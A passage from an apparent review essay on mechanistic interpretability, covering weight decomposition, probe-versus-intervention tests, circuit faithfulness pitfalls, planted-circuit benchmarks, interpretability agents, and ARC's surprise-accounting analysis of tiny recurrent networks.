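In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, which is tiny by current standards but much larger than the toy networks. Their version adds a search for the most damaging ablations that the importance scores allow. If a part is unimportant on some input, removing any amount of it should not harm the model's performance on that input.

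The method split the model's 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 remained in use. The model needs about 205 of them for an average token. When the researchers kept only the parts with an importance above zero, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. Much of the model's skill therefore depends on details that the importance scores miss. In the adversarial test, a search of 20 steps changed the model's predictions moderately, by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence, but a search of 160 steps changed them by 25.3. The researchers say that the decomposition is clearly not robust at that level, although they doubt that complete robustness would be desirable.

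More encouragingly, the model used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts (by a slightly different count) each time the researchers repeated the decomposition, with between half and four times as many parts available. With transcoders, a popular method that decomposes activations, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. If the count depended mainly on the researcher's settings, it should have grown in this decomposition too.

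Human concepts enter when someone labels the parts. Many parts are easy to label. One responds to the word "it", another to forms of "to be", and a third to words such as "and", "or" and "but". But two parts respond mainly to the tokens just after the start of a text, and the automatic labelling procedure missed this. These two parts were already separate, so familiar concepts only made their descriptions wrong.

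The decomposition also found structure that spans several attention heads. In the second layer, two parts that are active on more than 96% of tokens work together across heads to direct attention to recent tokens. Removing one of them sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other parts of the same kind made little difference. A head-by-head analysis would probably have credited most of this behaviour to a single head, the one researchers would normally call a "previous token head". The researchers already had a concept for this behaviour, but without the decomposition they would have looked for it in the wrong place.

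### Searching for what people do not know

None of these methods tests whether what it isolates is new to people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) set out to find knowledge that was new to people, in the experiment with chess grandmasters and AlphaZero, which had learned the game by playing against itself. AlphaZero's network is far larger than the small networks trained on exact tasks. Chess also has no practical rule for finding the best move in every position, so researchers cannot check an explanation against known answers as they can with parity.

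A concept in this study is a pattern in the network's activations that certain chess positions share. The researchers filtered candidate concepts for novelty and teachability. The novelty filter removed concepts already present in human games, leaving patterns specific to AlphaZero's play. The teachability filter removed concepts that another network could not learn from example positions. The positions that best represented each remaining concept became the puzzles on which the four grandmasters improved.

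Four players are a small sample, and practice with puzzles of one kind may explain part of the improvement. The filters also limit what the search can find. Human games record what people have played, and a player may understand an idea without having had the chance to use it. The teachability filter is biased in the opposite direction, since it would discard a concept too strange for any learner to pick up, which might be the most unfamiliar thing in the network.

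Even so, the study reverses the usual order of interpretation, because the researchers had a pattern and a set of positions before they could describe the pattern. The grandmasters learned which positions belong together and which moves work in them. The puzzles do not show how AlphaZero's network computes the pattern from the pieces on the board.

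## How can an explanation without a familiar name be tested?

A recognised algorithm is easier to check because we already know what it computes. Once Nanda and colleagues had spotted trigonometric identities in the network that adds modulo 113, they only had to show that the network used them, since the identities were already known to add angles. We have no such prior knowledge of an unfamiliar algorithm, so all the support for it has to come from tests. The weakest tests show that some information is present in a network, and stronger ones show that the network uses it. The most demanding tests check whether an explanation is complete enough for somebody else to predict what the network will do, or to rebuild it.

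### Information that a network holds but does not use

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to predict some quantity, such as an intermediate result of a calculation. They measure the fit with R², the share of the quantity's variation that the probe accounts for. An R² near 1 on new inputs shows that the information can be easily extracted from the activations, but not that the rest of the network uses it.

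Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, demonstrated the difference on a task whose obvious algorithm fits on one line. Their transformers receive a number N, a base B and a position D, and have to give the digit at that position in the base-B form of N:

answer = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down. In base 16, for example, 200 is 12 sixteens and 8 ones, so the answer is 12 for D = 1 and 8 for D = 0. The formula suggests four steps: raise B to the power D, divide N by the result, round down, and take the remainder.

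The researchers trained three ten-layer transformers on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that did not occur in training. The researchers then used probes to find every step of the formula in the networks. The last column of the table shows how well a weighted sum of N, B and D alone predicts each quantity.

| Quantity | Where the probe worked best | R² of the probe | R² from N, B and D alone |
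|---|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | Position of D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N / Bᴰ | Position of D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| N / Bᴰ rounded down | Position of D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | Output, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The quantities even appear in the right order, so a researcher who stopped here would have had good reason to report that the network follows the formula.

Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions read from the position of D. They ran the network on one problem but replaced everything the outputs read from that position with the values from a second problem, the donor. Suppose the first problem asks for the sixteens digit of 200, and the donor for the sixteens digit of 100, which is 6. If the outputs read the quotient N / Bᴰ from the position of D, the donor's quotient should change the answer. But when the donor differed only in N, or only in B, the networks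 kept giving the original answer in 100% of cases. When the donor differed only in D, they gave the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases. The outputs therefore used that position only to select which digit to report.

The timing was also evidence against the formula. The quotients were easiest to read in layers 2 to 9, but accuracy was still 91% when Darade and Thorat blocked the outputs' attention to the position of D in those layers. Accuracy fell to 35% when they blocked it in layer 1 as well.

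Probes and interventions gave different results partly because probes could already recover the intermediate quantities well from networks with random weights, in some cases almost as well as after training. Attention mixes N and B into the position of D whatever the weights are, and a fitted sum over 384 activations can extract a good deal of information from that mixture. Darade and Thorat also suggest that because a transformer applies the same feed-forward weights at every position, processing that is useful at the output may also happen at the position of D, where nothing uses the result.

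Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of connections that could do the task on its own. The set they found, about 20% of the candidates, gave 93.4% accuracy. In it, N, B and D travel to the outputs mostly by separate routes and combine there. Their experiments rule out the route that the probes had suggested, but Darade and Thorat did not work out how the outputs combine the three numbers, so the outputs may still compute something like the formula.

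Random networks are a useful control for other measures too. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examined a popular method for scoring automatically written labels of patterns in language models' activations. The scores for trained and randomised models were much closer to each other than to the scores for a separate control.

### Circuits that score well for the wrong reason

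Researchers usually test a circuit by replacing the signals from everything outside it with zeros, averages, or signals from a different input (resampling). The circuit's faithfulness score measures how closely the resulting outputs match those of the intact network. Automated searches look for circuits with high scores.

In October 2026, Geng, Zhang and colleagues asked in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* whether this score is higher for the better of two circuits. They used four language-model tasks with published circuits and ten small networks with planted circuits. They made variants of equal size from each known circuit by swapping some of its components for others. They then checked how well each variant reproduced the intact network's behaviour on fresh inputs, mostly by counting how often the two gave the same answer.

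The variant with the better score often did worse on this second measure. This happened in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs with resampling, depending on the task, and in up to 70% with zeros. Among circuits that four established search methods had found in the language models, it happened in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs with resampling.

Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong preferences to what they call context distortion. The circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the network, but during the test they receive substitutes. A circuit can therefore score well because it works with the substitutes rather than because it does what the network does. To check this, the team took 100 of the wrong preferences and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 cases the score then favoured the better circuit. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the candidate groups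 of connections was enough.

Many of the errors were small. Among the variants, the median loss from following the score with resampling was one percentage point in the language models and half a point in the small networks, but with zeros it was about 14 points in both. The second measure is also imperfect, because it too runs each circuit with resampled signals, and a circuit can give the right answers by the wrong mechanism. In the team's data, the circuits found by one search method agreed with the intact network more often, on average, than the planted circuit did on nine of the ten small networks. A search that maximised agreement could therefore miss the correct circuit.

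Predicting how the output will change is a stronger test of an explanation than checking whether it stays the same. If the outputs depend only on D, one kind of donor should leave the answer unchanged and another should switch it to a specific digit. Few wrong explanations would predict both results correctly. Rival explanations can still make the same prediction, as the coset interventions showed.

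### Planted answers

The easiest way to test whether a method recovers the right algorithm is to try it on a network built to run a known one. *Tracr* makes such networks by compiling programs into weights. One of its programs computes the fraction of symbols so far that are x. For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled transformer has 14 activations at each position. Twelve represent the input, one records whether the current symbol is an x, and one holds the fraction. A feed-forward layer computes whether each symbol is an x, and an attention head averages those values over the symbols so far to get the fraction. A good method should find this layer and this head, and no other components.

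When researchers have planted a known circuit in a network, they can count a method's mistakes in finding it. Precision is the share of the reported components that belong to the planted circuit, and recall is the share of the planted components that the method reports. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, describes faithfulness as too fuzzy a measure and therefore includes a network with a known circuit.

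Compiled weights are probably easier to interpret than trained ones. The Tracr compiler reserves separate directions in the activations for each variable throughout the network, whereas trained networks often store several variables in overlapping directions and spread one computation over redundant copies. Tracr also leaves out layer normalisation, which prevented decompilation of several trained networks. *Tracr* calls its networks "not necessarily realistic" and describes a way to make them less tidy by compressing the activations into fewer dimensions, so that the less important variables have to share directions.

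A later benchmark, InterpBench, trains a new network to imitate the compiled one, as Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* During training, swapping a component's activations between two inputs must have the same effect as swapping the matching variable in the program, and components outside the circuit must have as little effect as possible. The resulting weights look much like those of an ordinary network. But ordinary training doesn't push a network to keep each variable in one component, so these networks may still be more orderly than ordinary ones.

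Even when researchers deliberately build a known circuit into a network, the correct explanation can be ambiguous. Geng and colleagues translated the InterpBench circuits into lists of connections. For one circuit, the list of 30 connections left out part of what the circuit's components did, and they needed 587 connections to reproduce it exactly.

A more serious limitation for unfamiliar algorithms is that people wrote the planted programs. To sort a list, Tracr's program counts how many numbers are smaller than each number, which gives that number's place in the sorted list. The trained network that Huang and colleagues decompiled instead repeatedly found the next larger number. A method could do well on every planted program and still miss the algorithms that training produces. Programs generated at random, like the automata that van Rossem and Saxe used, would be a fairer test, since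 no researcher would recognise them.

### Rebuilding a network from its description

If an explanation is complete, somebody who has never seen the network should be able to build one that works the same way. Mehta, Singh and colleagues tried this with language models in place of people in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (November 2026). Agents based on Anthropic's Claude models first wrote transformers for 17 tasks by setting the weights in code, without training. Thirteen of the tasks were algorithmic, such as multiplication, sorting and finding the greatest common divisor, and four involved language, such as judging whether a film review is positive.

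The strongest agent, Opus 5.5, then described the best network for each task in at most 200 words. A fresh session received the description and the task, and wrote a new network. The team did this twice per task. All 26 rebuilt networks for the algorithmic tasks got all 2,000 hidden examples right.

Control sessions, which received the task but no description, also scored 100% on all 13 algorithmic tasks. The agent evidently knew how to write a network that sorts or multiplies, so it might well have scored 100% from a vague or mistaken description too. The accuracy of the rebuilt networks is therefore almost no evidence of the descriptions' quality. The team also could not compare mistakes, because neither the original networks nor the rebuilt ones made any. The description for one task, finding a number's smallest prime factor, includes the statement that there is "no error pattern to match".

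The greatest common divisor shows how much accuracy can hide. One of the agents' networks repeatedly replaces the pair A, B with the difference between the two numbers and the smaller of them. From 84 and 36 it goes through

(84, 36) → (48, 36) → (12, 36) → (24, 12) → (12, 12) → (0, 12) → (12, 0)

and the answer is 12. A more compact network replaces A with its distance from the nearest multiple of B and then swaps the two numbers:

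(84, 36) → (36, 12) → (12, 0)

Both versions give the right answer, so a session that read a description of one and built the other would still get full marks.

The size of the networks is better evidence that the descriptions conveyed something. On the algorithmic tasks, the rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while the controls had 2,043 times as many. But nothing required the controls to be small, and a description can convey a network's size without conveying its algorithm. The language tasks are more informative because networks make mistakes on them. The rebuilt networks' errors on these tasks had an average correlation of 0.74 with the originals' errors, compared with 0.51 for the controls.

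The 200-word limit was also high enough to list every parameter of many of the networks, since the smallest fully accurate ones that Opus 5.5 wrote for the algorithmic tasks had a median of 166 parameters. The published descriptions do explain the mechanisms, but Opus 5.5 wrote them from the code that sets the weights, which is far easier to read than the weights of a trained network. Mehta and colleagues report that the agents mostly used textbook algorithms and do not yet invent new computational principles. So nobody has used this method to show that a description captures an unfamiliar algorithm in a trained network.

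Two changes would make the test much harder to pass using prior knowledge. The rebuilder could receive the description without the task, and would then have to work out what to compute from the description alone. The original could also be a network that makes mistakes, such as ARC's 432-weight network. A network rebuilt from a good explanation should fail on the same lists as the original.

### Puzzles with no published answer

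In *Mech Interp Puzzles*, Bau Lab invites the public to reverse-engineer a series of small trained networks. The challenges in McDougall's *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* (2023) inspired the series. Solvers know the task and get all the weights. They submit a notebook that presents the algorithm and evidence for it. The networks learned their tasks by training, so there is no source program to compare a solution with.

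Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026), the April puzzle, has two networks that find the largest number in a list. One handles single digits with a single attention layer. The other handles numbers up to 99, which it receives as separate digits and must combine. Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026), the May puzzle, has a 9,600-parameter transformer that counts the distinct letters in a sequence of ten, each from a to j.

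One solver's account, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, describes an algorithm that few people would think of writing, because a programmer would treat all ten letters alike. According to the solver, the network splits the letters into four groups, and each of the four heads in its second attention layer counts one group.

| Letters | How the network counts them |
|---|---|
| b | A second-layer head attends to b if it is there and to the start marker if it is not. The difference adds one to the count. |
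| f | Another head does the same for f, but falls back on d, g or h. |
| a, d, g, h | Each first-layer head looks for one of these letters and leaves a trace of it at later positions. A second-layer head reads all the traces from the last suitable position. |
| c, e, i, j | Each first-layer head leaves a trace of one of these letters at the answer position. The traces weaken a second-layer head's attention to the start marker, which normally pushes the count down. |

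If the input contains only a, b, c and f, each group adds one and the answer is four. The last mechanism is the oddest because it raises the count by cancelling something that keeps it low. The head's score for the start marker is 19.2 when none of c, e, i and j is present, and falls to 11.6, 8.9, 6.3 and 3.6 when one, two, three and four of them are present.

The solver tested this account with interventions whose results the account predicts in detail. Replacing one second-layer head's output with its average reduced accuracy to 0% on inputs containing letters from that head's group and left accuracy at 100% on other inputs. The network's predicted count dropped by about the number of that group's letters in the input. Forcing the third head to read the last suitable position kept accuracy at 100%, but forcing it to read the first suitable position reduced accuracy to 0.2%.

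These results are strong evidence for the division into groups, whether or not the algorithm has a name. But the solver chose the tests, and they cover only one network. Nothing in the task distinguishes b from f, so a network with a different random start would probably divide the letters differently.

In these puzzles, solvers know what task the network performs. The trading firm Jane Street set a harder problem in *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, where solvers had to work out the network's purpose themselves. It released all the weights of a network that its staff had designed to output 0 for almost every input. The designers knew the answer but were not sure that anyone could find it. The puzzle combines the advantages of a planted algorithm and a blind test.

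### Agents that interpret networks

Language-model agents can now run the whole cycle of guessing and testing on their own, but judging their explanations is difficult. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits with published explanations. The agent's explanations matched the published ones fairly well. But when the team asked Opus 4.1 about the best-known circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed the components and their functions from memory. It could also guess plausible mechanisms for other tasks. On average, the agent did no better than a model given a fixed set of experimental results in a single prompt.

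The published explanations were also not always right. Researchers had labelled one attention head a "previous-token head", but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time, so an agent that described this head correctly would have lost marks.

Khan and colleagues avoided both problems by using 84 planted circuits from InterpBench, with 163 components in total. They told the agent which components belonged to each circuit and gave it five examples of inputs and outputs. The agent had to work out what each component did and what the task was. It observed a component, proposed a hypothesis, wrote code to test the hypothesis with an intervention, and tried again if the test failed.

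| Model behind the agent | Tasks identified | Component descriptions (0 to 1) | Soundness of planned tests (0 to 2) | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 0.46 | 1.71 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 0.58 | 1.24 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.59 | 1.41 | 80% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 25% | 0.25 | 0.71 | 62% |

The three stronger models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but they had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, yet almost half of its code failed. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

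Agents can also reach a correct answer without good evidence. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It identified the task as often as their own agent did, but ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

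Human judges rated two models' descriptions of a ten-component circuit from Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. They rated eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions as correct, but only one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini often treated a component as causing the answer because the answer could be read from it. Using probes can lead to the same mistake.

There is some evidence that repeated testing helps. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports that agents that tested competing hypotheses explained neurons and other internal features better than one-shot labels did. But none of these studies had an agent look for an algorithm that nobody had described before. Agents may be even more inclined than people to interpret what they find as a familiar algorithm, since they have read so much published work.

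Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no reference explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the network's output. The team used this to score proposed groupings of heads from −1 (worst) to 1 (best). Across the five tasks they scored, random groupings averaged −0.28 to −0.18, the agent's groupings averaged −0.13 to 0.07, and the published ones scored 0.02 to 0.21. The test would work just as well for heads whose job has no name. However, it checks only whether heads do the same job, so an agent could group them correctly and still describe the job wrongly.

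## How much of a very small network can be fully explained?

The tests in the last section can expose a wrong explanation, but they don't show whether an explanation is complete. ARC applies a standard for completeness in its work on AlgZoo, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 weights that it released in January 2026. The standard doesn't refer to human concepts, so it suits unfamiliar algorithms as well as textbook ones. ARC's main test cases are three recurrent networks, with 10, 32 and 432 weights, that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest is the only one that ARC is confident it fully understands.

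### An explanation as an estimate

For ARC, explaining a trained network means producing a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs, which is an estimate derived by reasoning from the weights. Running the network on random inputs and counting the right answers also gives an estimate, often a very good one, but doesn't show why the network performs as it does.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a network that takes a string of bits. Suppose a rough argument from the weights suggests that the network's average output is 0, but a hundred random inputs all give an output of 1. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimate may count only the hundred inputs checked, so with 20-bit inputs, of which there are about a million, it would rise from 0 to roughly 0.0001.

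The rule is meant to stop anyone from using a pattern before finding a reason for it in the weights. It looks perverse here because the sampler is almost certainly right. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Michael Winer extends the rule to the inside of a network. If two neurons rise and fall together on a hundred samples, we may not assume in a mechanistic estimate that they generally do. Winer also admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

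Some mechanistic estimates are worthless. Before any analysis, one could estimate that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time. ARC therefore measures the quality of an estimate in two ways, of which the simpler compares its squared error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computing. For a network with accuracy p, the average squared error after N random inputs is

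p(1 − p) / N

The 432-weight network is right 95.3% of the time. Estimating that accuracy from a hundred runs typically gives an error of about 2.1 percentage points, and ten thousand runs reduce the error to about 0.2. A mechanistic method has to come as close with the same amount of arithmetic. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC averages the error over many versions of the network, made by adding noise to the weights. Training new networks from different random starts would be a better test but would take more computation.

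ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling if it is given suitable advice about the network's structure. The intuition is that if a network's average output differs from what a simple argument predicts by more than chance would explain, something in the network's structure must be responsible, and the advice could describe it.

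### Counting surprises

The second measure, surprise accounting, is stricter. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) defines it with a sum:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The unit is the bit, the surprise of correctly calling one toss of a fair coin. An event with a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ has k bits of surprise. The first term counts the coincidences the explanation relies on, and the second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still seems to someone who has the explanation.

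ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its two halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as correctly guessing 256 coin tosses in a row.

| What the explanation points out | Its own surprise | Surprise that remains | Total, in bits |
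|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR, which is TRUE for three of its four inputs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last row shows that one half always outputs the opposite of the other, so one of them must be TRUE. The last step depends on the pattern of NOT gates, which hardly reduces the total when it first appears. A researcher who kept only the observations that immediately reduced the total by a large amount would have discarded that pattern.

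ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. If only one random set of weights in 2⁴⁰ performed as well as a trained network, training would have contributed about 40 bits of selection. An explanation amounts to full understanding when its total surprise is no larger than the amount of selection, because then no coincidence remains for a better explanation to remove. The count depends on which alternatives one considers possible and how likely one takes each to be. For example, counting one bit for the final OR gate assumes that it had to be either an OR or an AND, with equal probability.

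A compact proof has to allow for the worst way small deviations could combine, while a mechanistic estimate may assume that parts of a network are unrelated until someone points out a connection. On one of the small transformers that Gross and colleagues had used for compact proofs, ARC's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the minimums the proofs guaranteed. The drawback is that new evidence can overturn an estimate but not a proof.

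### The network with ten weights

The smallest of the three networks is the trained counterpart of the two-neuron network that ARC built by hand. It receives x and then y, and picks the position of the smaller. ARC first rescales the neurons, which changes no output, so that the first receives each new number with weight +1 and the second with weight −1. When y arrives, the neurons become

new first = ReLU(−p · first + q · second + y)

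new second = ReLU(r · first − s · second − y)

In the trained network, p and s lie between 0 and 1, while q and r are at least 1. The signs of the output weights mean that an active first neuron favours the first position and an active second neuron favours the second. The second position's lead over the first is therefore

lead = v · new second − u · new first

where u and v are positive.

Suppose x is positive. After the first input, the neurons hold x and 0, so after the second they hold ReLU(y − px) and ReLU(rx − y). That leaves three cases:

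- If y is less than px, only the second neuron is active. The network picks the second position, which is right because y is smaller than x.
- If y is more than rx, only the first neuron is active. The network picks the first position, which is also right.
- If y lies between px and rx, both neurons are active, and the lead is (vr + up)x − (u + v)y.

When x is negative, there are three more cases of the same kind, with q and s in place of p and r. The six cases divide the plane of inputs into wedges that meet at the origin, and within each wedge the lead is a fixed multiple of x minus a fixed multiple of y.

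The network is always correct in four of the wedges. In the other two, where x and y are close together, it is always correct only if the two multiples are equal, because only then is the lead positive exactly when x is larger than y. Training made the multiples equal to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹). If they were 2,049 and 2,048, for example, the inputs x = 1 and y = 1.0003 would produce a lead of about +0.39, and the network would wrongly pick y as the smaller number.

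The error rate follows from a little geometry. ARC draws both inputs from the standard bell curve, so every direction in the plane is equally likely. The network is wrong only between the line x = y and the line on which its lead is zero. The slopes of these lines differ by about 1/2,048, which near 45 degrees makes an angle of half that, measured in radians. There are two such slivers, one on each side of the origin, so together they cover about 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full turn of 2π:

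1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000

This is very close to the error rate ARC measured. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

ARC counts the surprise as follows:

- 10 bits for the signs of the ten weights
- 4 bits for whether p, q, r and s are larger or smaller than 1
- 4 bits for which multiple is larger in each of the four safe wedges
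- 22 bits for the near-equality in the other two, at 11 bits each

The total is 40 bits, with almost nothing left unexplained, since the calculated error rate is nearly exact. The third item seems unnecessary. In the first case above, for instance, the lead is v(rx − y), so the multiple of x is larger whenever r is larger than 1, which the second item already covers. Dropping the third item would reduce the count to 36, which would not change the verdict. The comparison with training is less certain. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection in training, because training probably had to make the two multiples nearly equal, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

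The analysis also shows how to repair the network. If p, q, r and s are all exactly 1, the range between px and rx vanishes, and so do the two troublesome wedges. Setting the output weights to +1 and −1 as well gives the hand-built network described earlier. Its lead is 2(x − y) for every pair of inputs, so it is right whenever the numbers differ.

### From 10 weights to 32

The next network has four neurons, reads three numbers, and is right 98.5% of the time. It already has so many wedges that ARC would not accept checking each one separately as an adequate explanation. The researchers instead used approximate symmetries in the weights. When two parts of a calculation are nearly mirror images, working out one is enough for both, with only a small error.

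The researchers produced two estimates by choosing which symmetries to use, and one needs less computing than the other. Both are roughly as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computing, but ARC is less sure that they amount to full understanding. The researchers again built a better network by hand, this time with 99.99% accuracy.

Checking wedges one by one becomes impractical in deeper networks. The 432-weight network has 16 neurons and processes ten numbers, so there are 160 points at which a neuron can be active or inactive, and 2¹⁶⁰ combinations in principle. Only a small fraction of these can occur, but their number still grows exponentially with the length of the list. At 32 bits per weight, the network holds 13,824 bits, and training cannot have contributed more than that. An explanation that used even one bit for each region would soon exceed this limit and would take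 far longer than sampling.

### Running maxima in the 432-weight network

ARC therefore searched the largest of the three networks for neurons with a recognisable job. It found five that form a nearly separate group, in which the important weights are close to +1, −1 or 0. ARC numbers the neurons from 0 to 15. With n₂ for the activation of neuron 2, and x now standing for the latest item, the first two follow approximately these rules:

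new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

These are the two neurons, mentioned earlier, that keep the running maximum. The proof that they do so uses a simple identity:

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

Suppose n₂ + n₄ equals m, the largest number so far (or zero, if every number has been negative). When the next number, x, arrives, neuron 2 takes the value m and neuron 4 takes the value max(x, m) − m. Their sum is max(x, m), the new running maximum. Both neurons start at zero, so the sum is correct at the start and therefore at every step.

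Three more neurons build on this pair:

new n₆ = ReLU(n₂ − x)

new n₇ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

new n₁ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

By the same identity, neuron 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest item. Because n₂ lags one step behind the running maximum, neuron 6 holds the largest of all the items except the second-to-latest, minus the latest item. ARC calls this a leave-one-out maximum.

Neuron 1 leaves out the item before that. Just before x arrives, n₇ contains the full maximum and n₆ contains the maximum without the item that was then second to last. Subtracting n₇ and adding n₂ + n₄ cancels the full maximum, leaving the maximum without that item.

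With weights of exactly +1, −1 and 0, the list 2, 6, 3, 1 produces these activations:

| After reading | n₂ | n₄ | n₆ | n₇ | n₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

In the last row, neuron 6 leaves out the 3 and the maximum is still 6, so the neuron holds 6 − 1 = 5. Neuron 1 leaves out the 6 and the maximum is only 3, so the neuron holds 3 − 1 = 2. A leave-one-out maximum drops from the largest number to the second-largest exactly when the missing item is the largest, so a full set of them shows where the largest number is and how big the second-largest is.

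The leave-one-out maxima do not quite reveal where the second-largest number is. The lists 3, 5, 1, 0 and 1, 5, 3, 0 have the same maxima (5, 3, 5, 5) but different right answers, so a network needs something else to distinguish them. Still, ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and uses them to reach 99% accuracy. Part of the remaining 1% may arise because zero is also a candidate for each maximum. In about 1% of random lists (11 in 1,024), at most one of the ten numbers is positive, so zero takes the place of the second-largest number in the maxima.

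Few programmers would keep ten separate maxima to find a second-largest number. The usual method is to remember the two largest numbers so far and their positions, and update them with each new item. This part of the network is unfamiliar, but any programmer can follow it once somebody has written out the formula for neuron 6.

### What the five neurons leave out

The hand-built network has 22 neurons, and the trained one has 16. ARC has not matched most of the trained neurons to hand-built ones, so the hand-built network's 99% accuracy shows that leave-one-out maxima are a good way to do the task, but not that the trained network uses them. The trained network might form only some of these maxima, or mix several in one neuron.

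Most of the remaining eleven neurons have strong connections to many others. The five above were easier to analyse because many of their weights are near zero, so ARC could treat them almost as a separate network.

Even for those five, the formulas are approximate. The error matters more with each neuron added, because neuron 1 depends on four others that are slightly off, and every neuron starts each new item from the inexact values of the previous item. ARC has not worked out how large these errors become. In a network that is wrong on one list in 21, they may decide whether an answer is right.

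As a result, this analysis does not yield the 95.3% figure, so ARC calls its explanation incomplete. ARC expects that a good estimate would have to combine features such as running maxima with the symmetry methods from the smaller networks, and that most of the work would have to be automated. It would consider even an estimate that only matches sampling a major research breakthrough. ARC has made this an open challenge and supplied five more networks of the same design, on which a good method should also work.

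### What readers found

Several people took up the challenge in the comments on ARC's post. One studied the signals that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the rest of the network and fitted them with a single formula:

signal = a(δ) × largest so far + b(δ) × second-largest so far

δ is the number of steps since the largest number arrived, and the second-largest number counts as zero if it is negative. Each neuron has its own coefficients a and b, which change with δ in regular patterns. The formula explained 99.2% of the variance overall, and about 95% on some subsets.

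This fits well with ARC's findings. A perfect leave-one-out maximum follows the formula with a = 1 and b = 0, except at the one value of δ where the missing item is the largest, which gives a = 0 and b = 1. The fit also covers neuron 8, which ARC had not described. But the reader only partly understood how the weights produce these patterns, had not examined ten of the other neurons, and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

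Martin Keane began with ablations. Removing almost any neuron sharply reduced accuracy, so the network seems to have few redundant neurons. Setting all but the two largest numbers in the list to zero raised accuracy to 100%. The network's mistakes on ordinary lists must therefore come from interference by the other eight numbers.

Keane then found that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads the list. The output weights turn the angle on the spiral into a position, so the rotation acts like a timer. The network also has to distinguish lists in which the largest number comes before the second-largest from lists in which it comes after. The main spiral has the same shape in both cases, but a second pattern, about a quarter as large, shifts the answer towards the correct one of the two positions. This mechanism is less like a program a person would write than anything else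 reported from this network.

Hilton asked Keane to turn the argument into a mechanistic estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing correlations from the weights instead of just observing them, though Hilton thought Keane was getting close. Keane replied with an analysis of which neurons are active at each step. Once these are known, ReLU acts linearly, so all the remaining steps combine into one matrix. The patterns of active neurons were fairly stable after a large number had arrived. Three directions accounted for 94% to 98% of the variance in the logits when the largest number came first, and one direction accounted for 87% to 93% when it came second.

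This description simplifies the network considerably but does not provide an estimate. It needs a separate matrix for each of the 90 ways to place the two largest numbers in the list, and its formula includes only those two numbers. The network makes no mistakes on lists containing only those two numbers, so explaining its mistakes on ordinary lists would require including the other eight.

Later in 2026, Hilton wrote that the comments were the only work specifically on these networks in the previous six months, that their progress was "fairly marginal", and that the challenge was not much closer to a solution. Nobody appears to have published a solution since.

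### Starting from random weights

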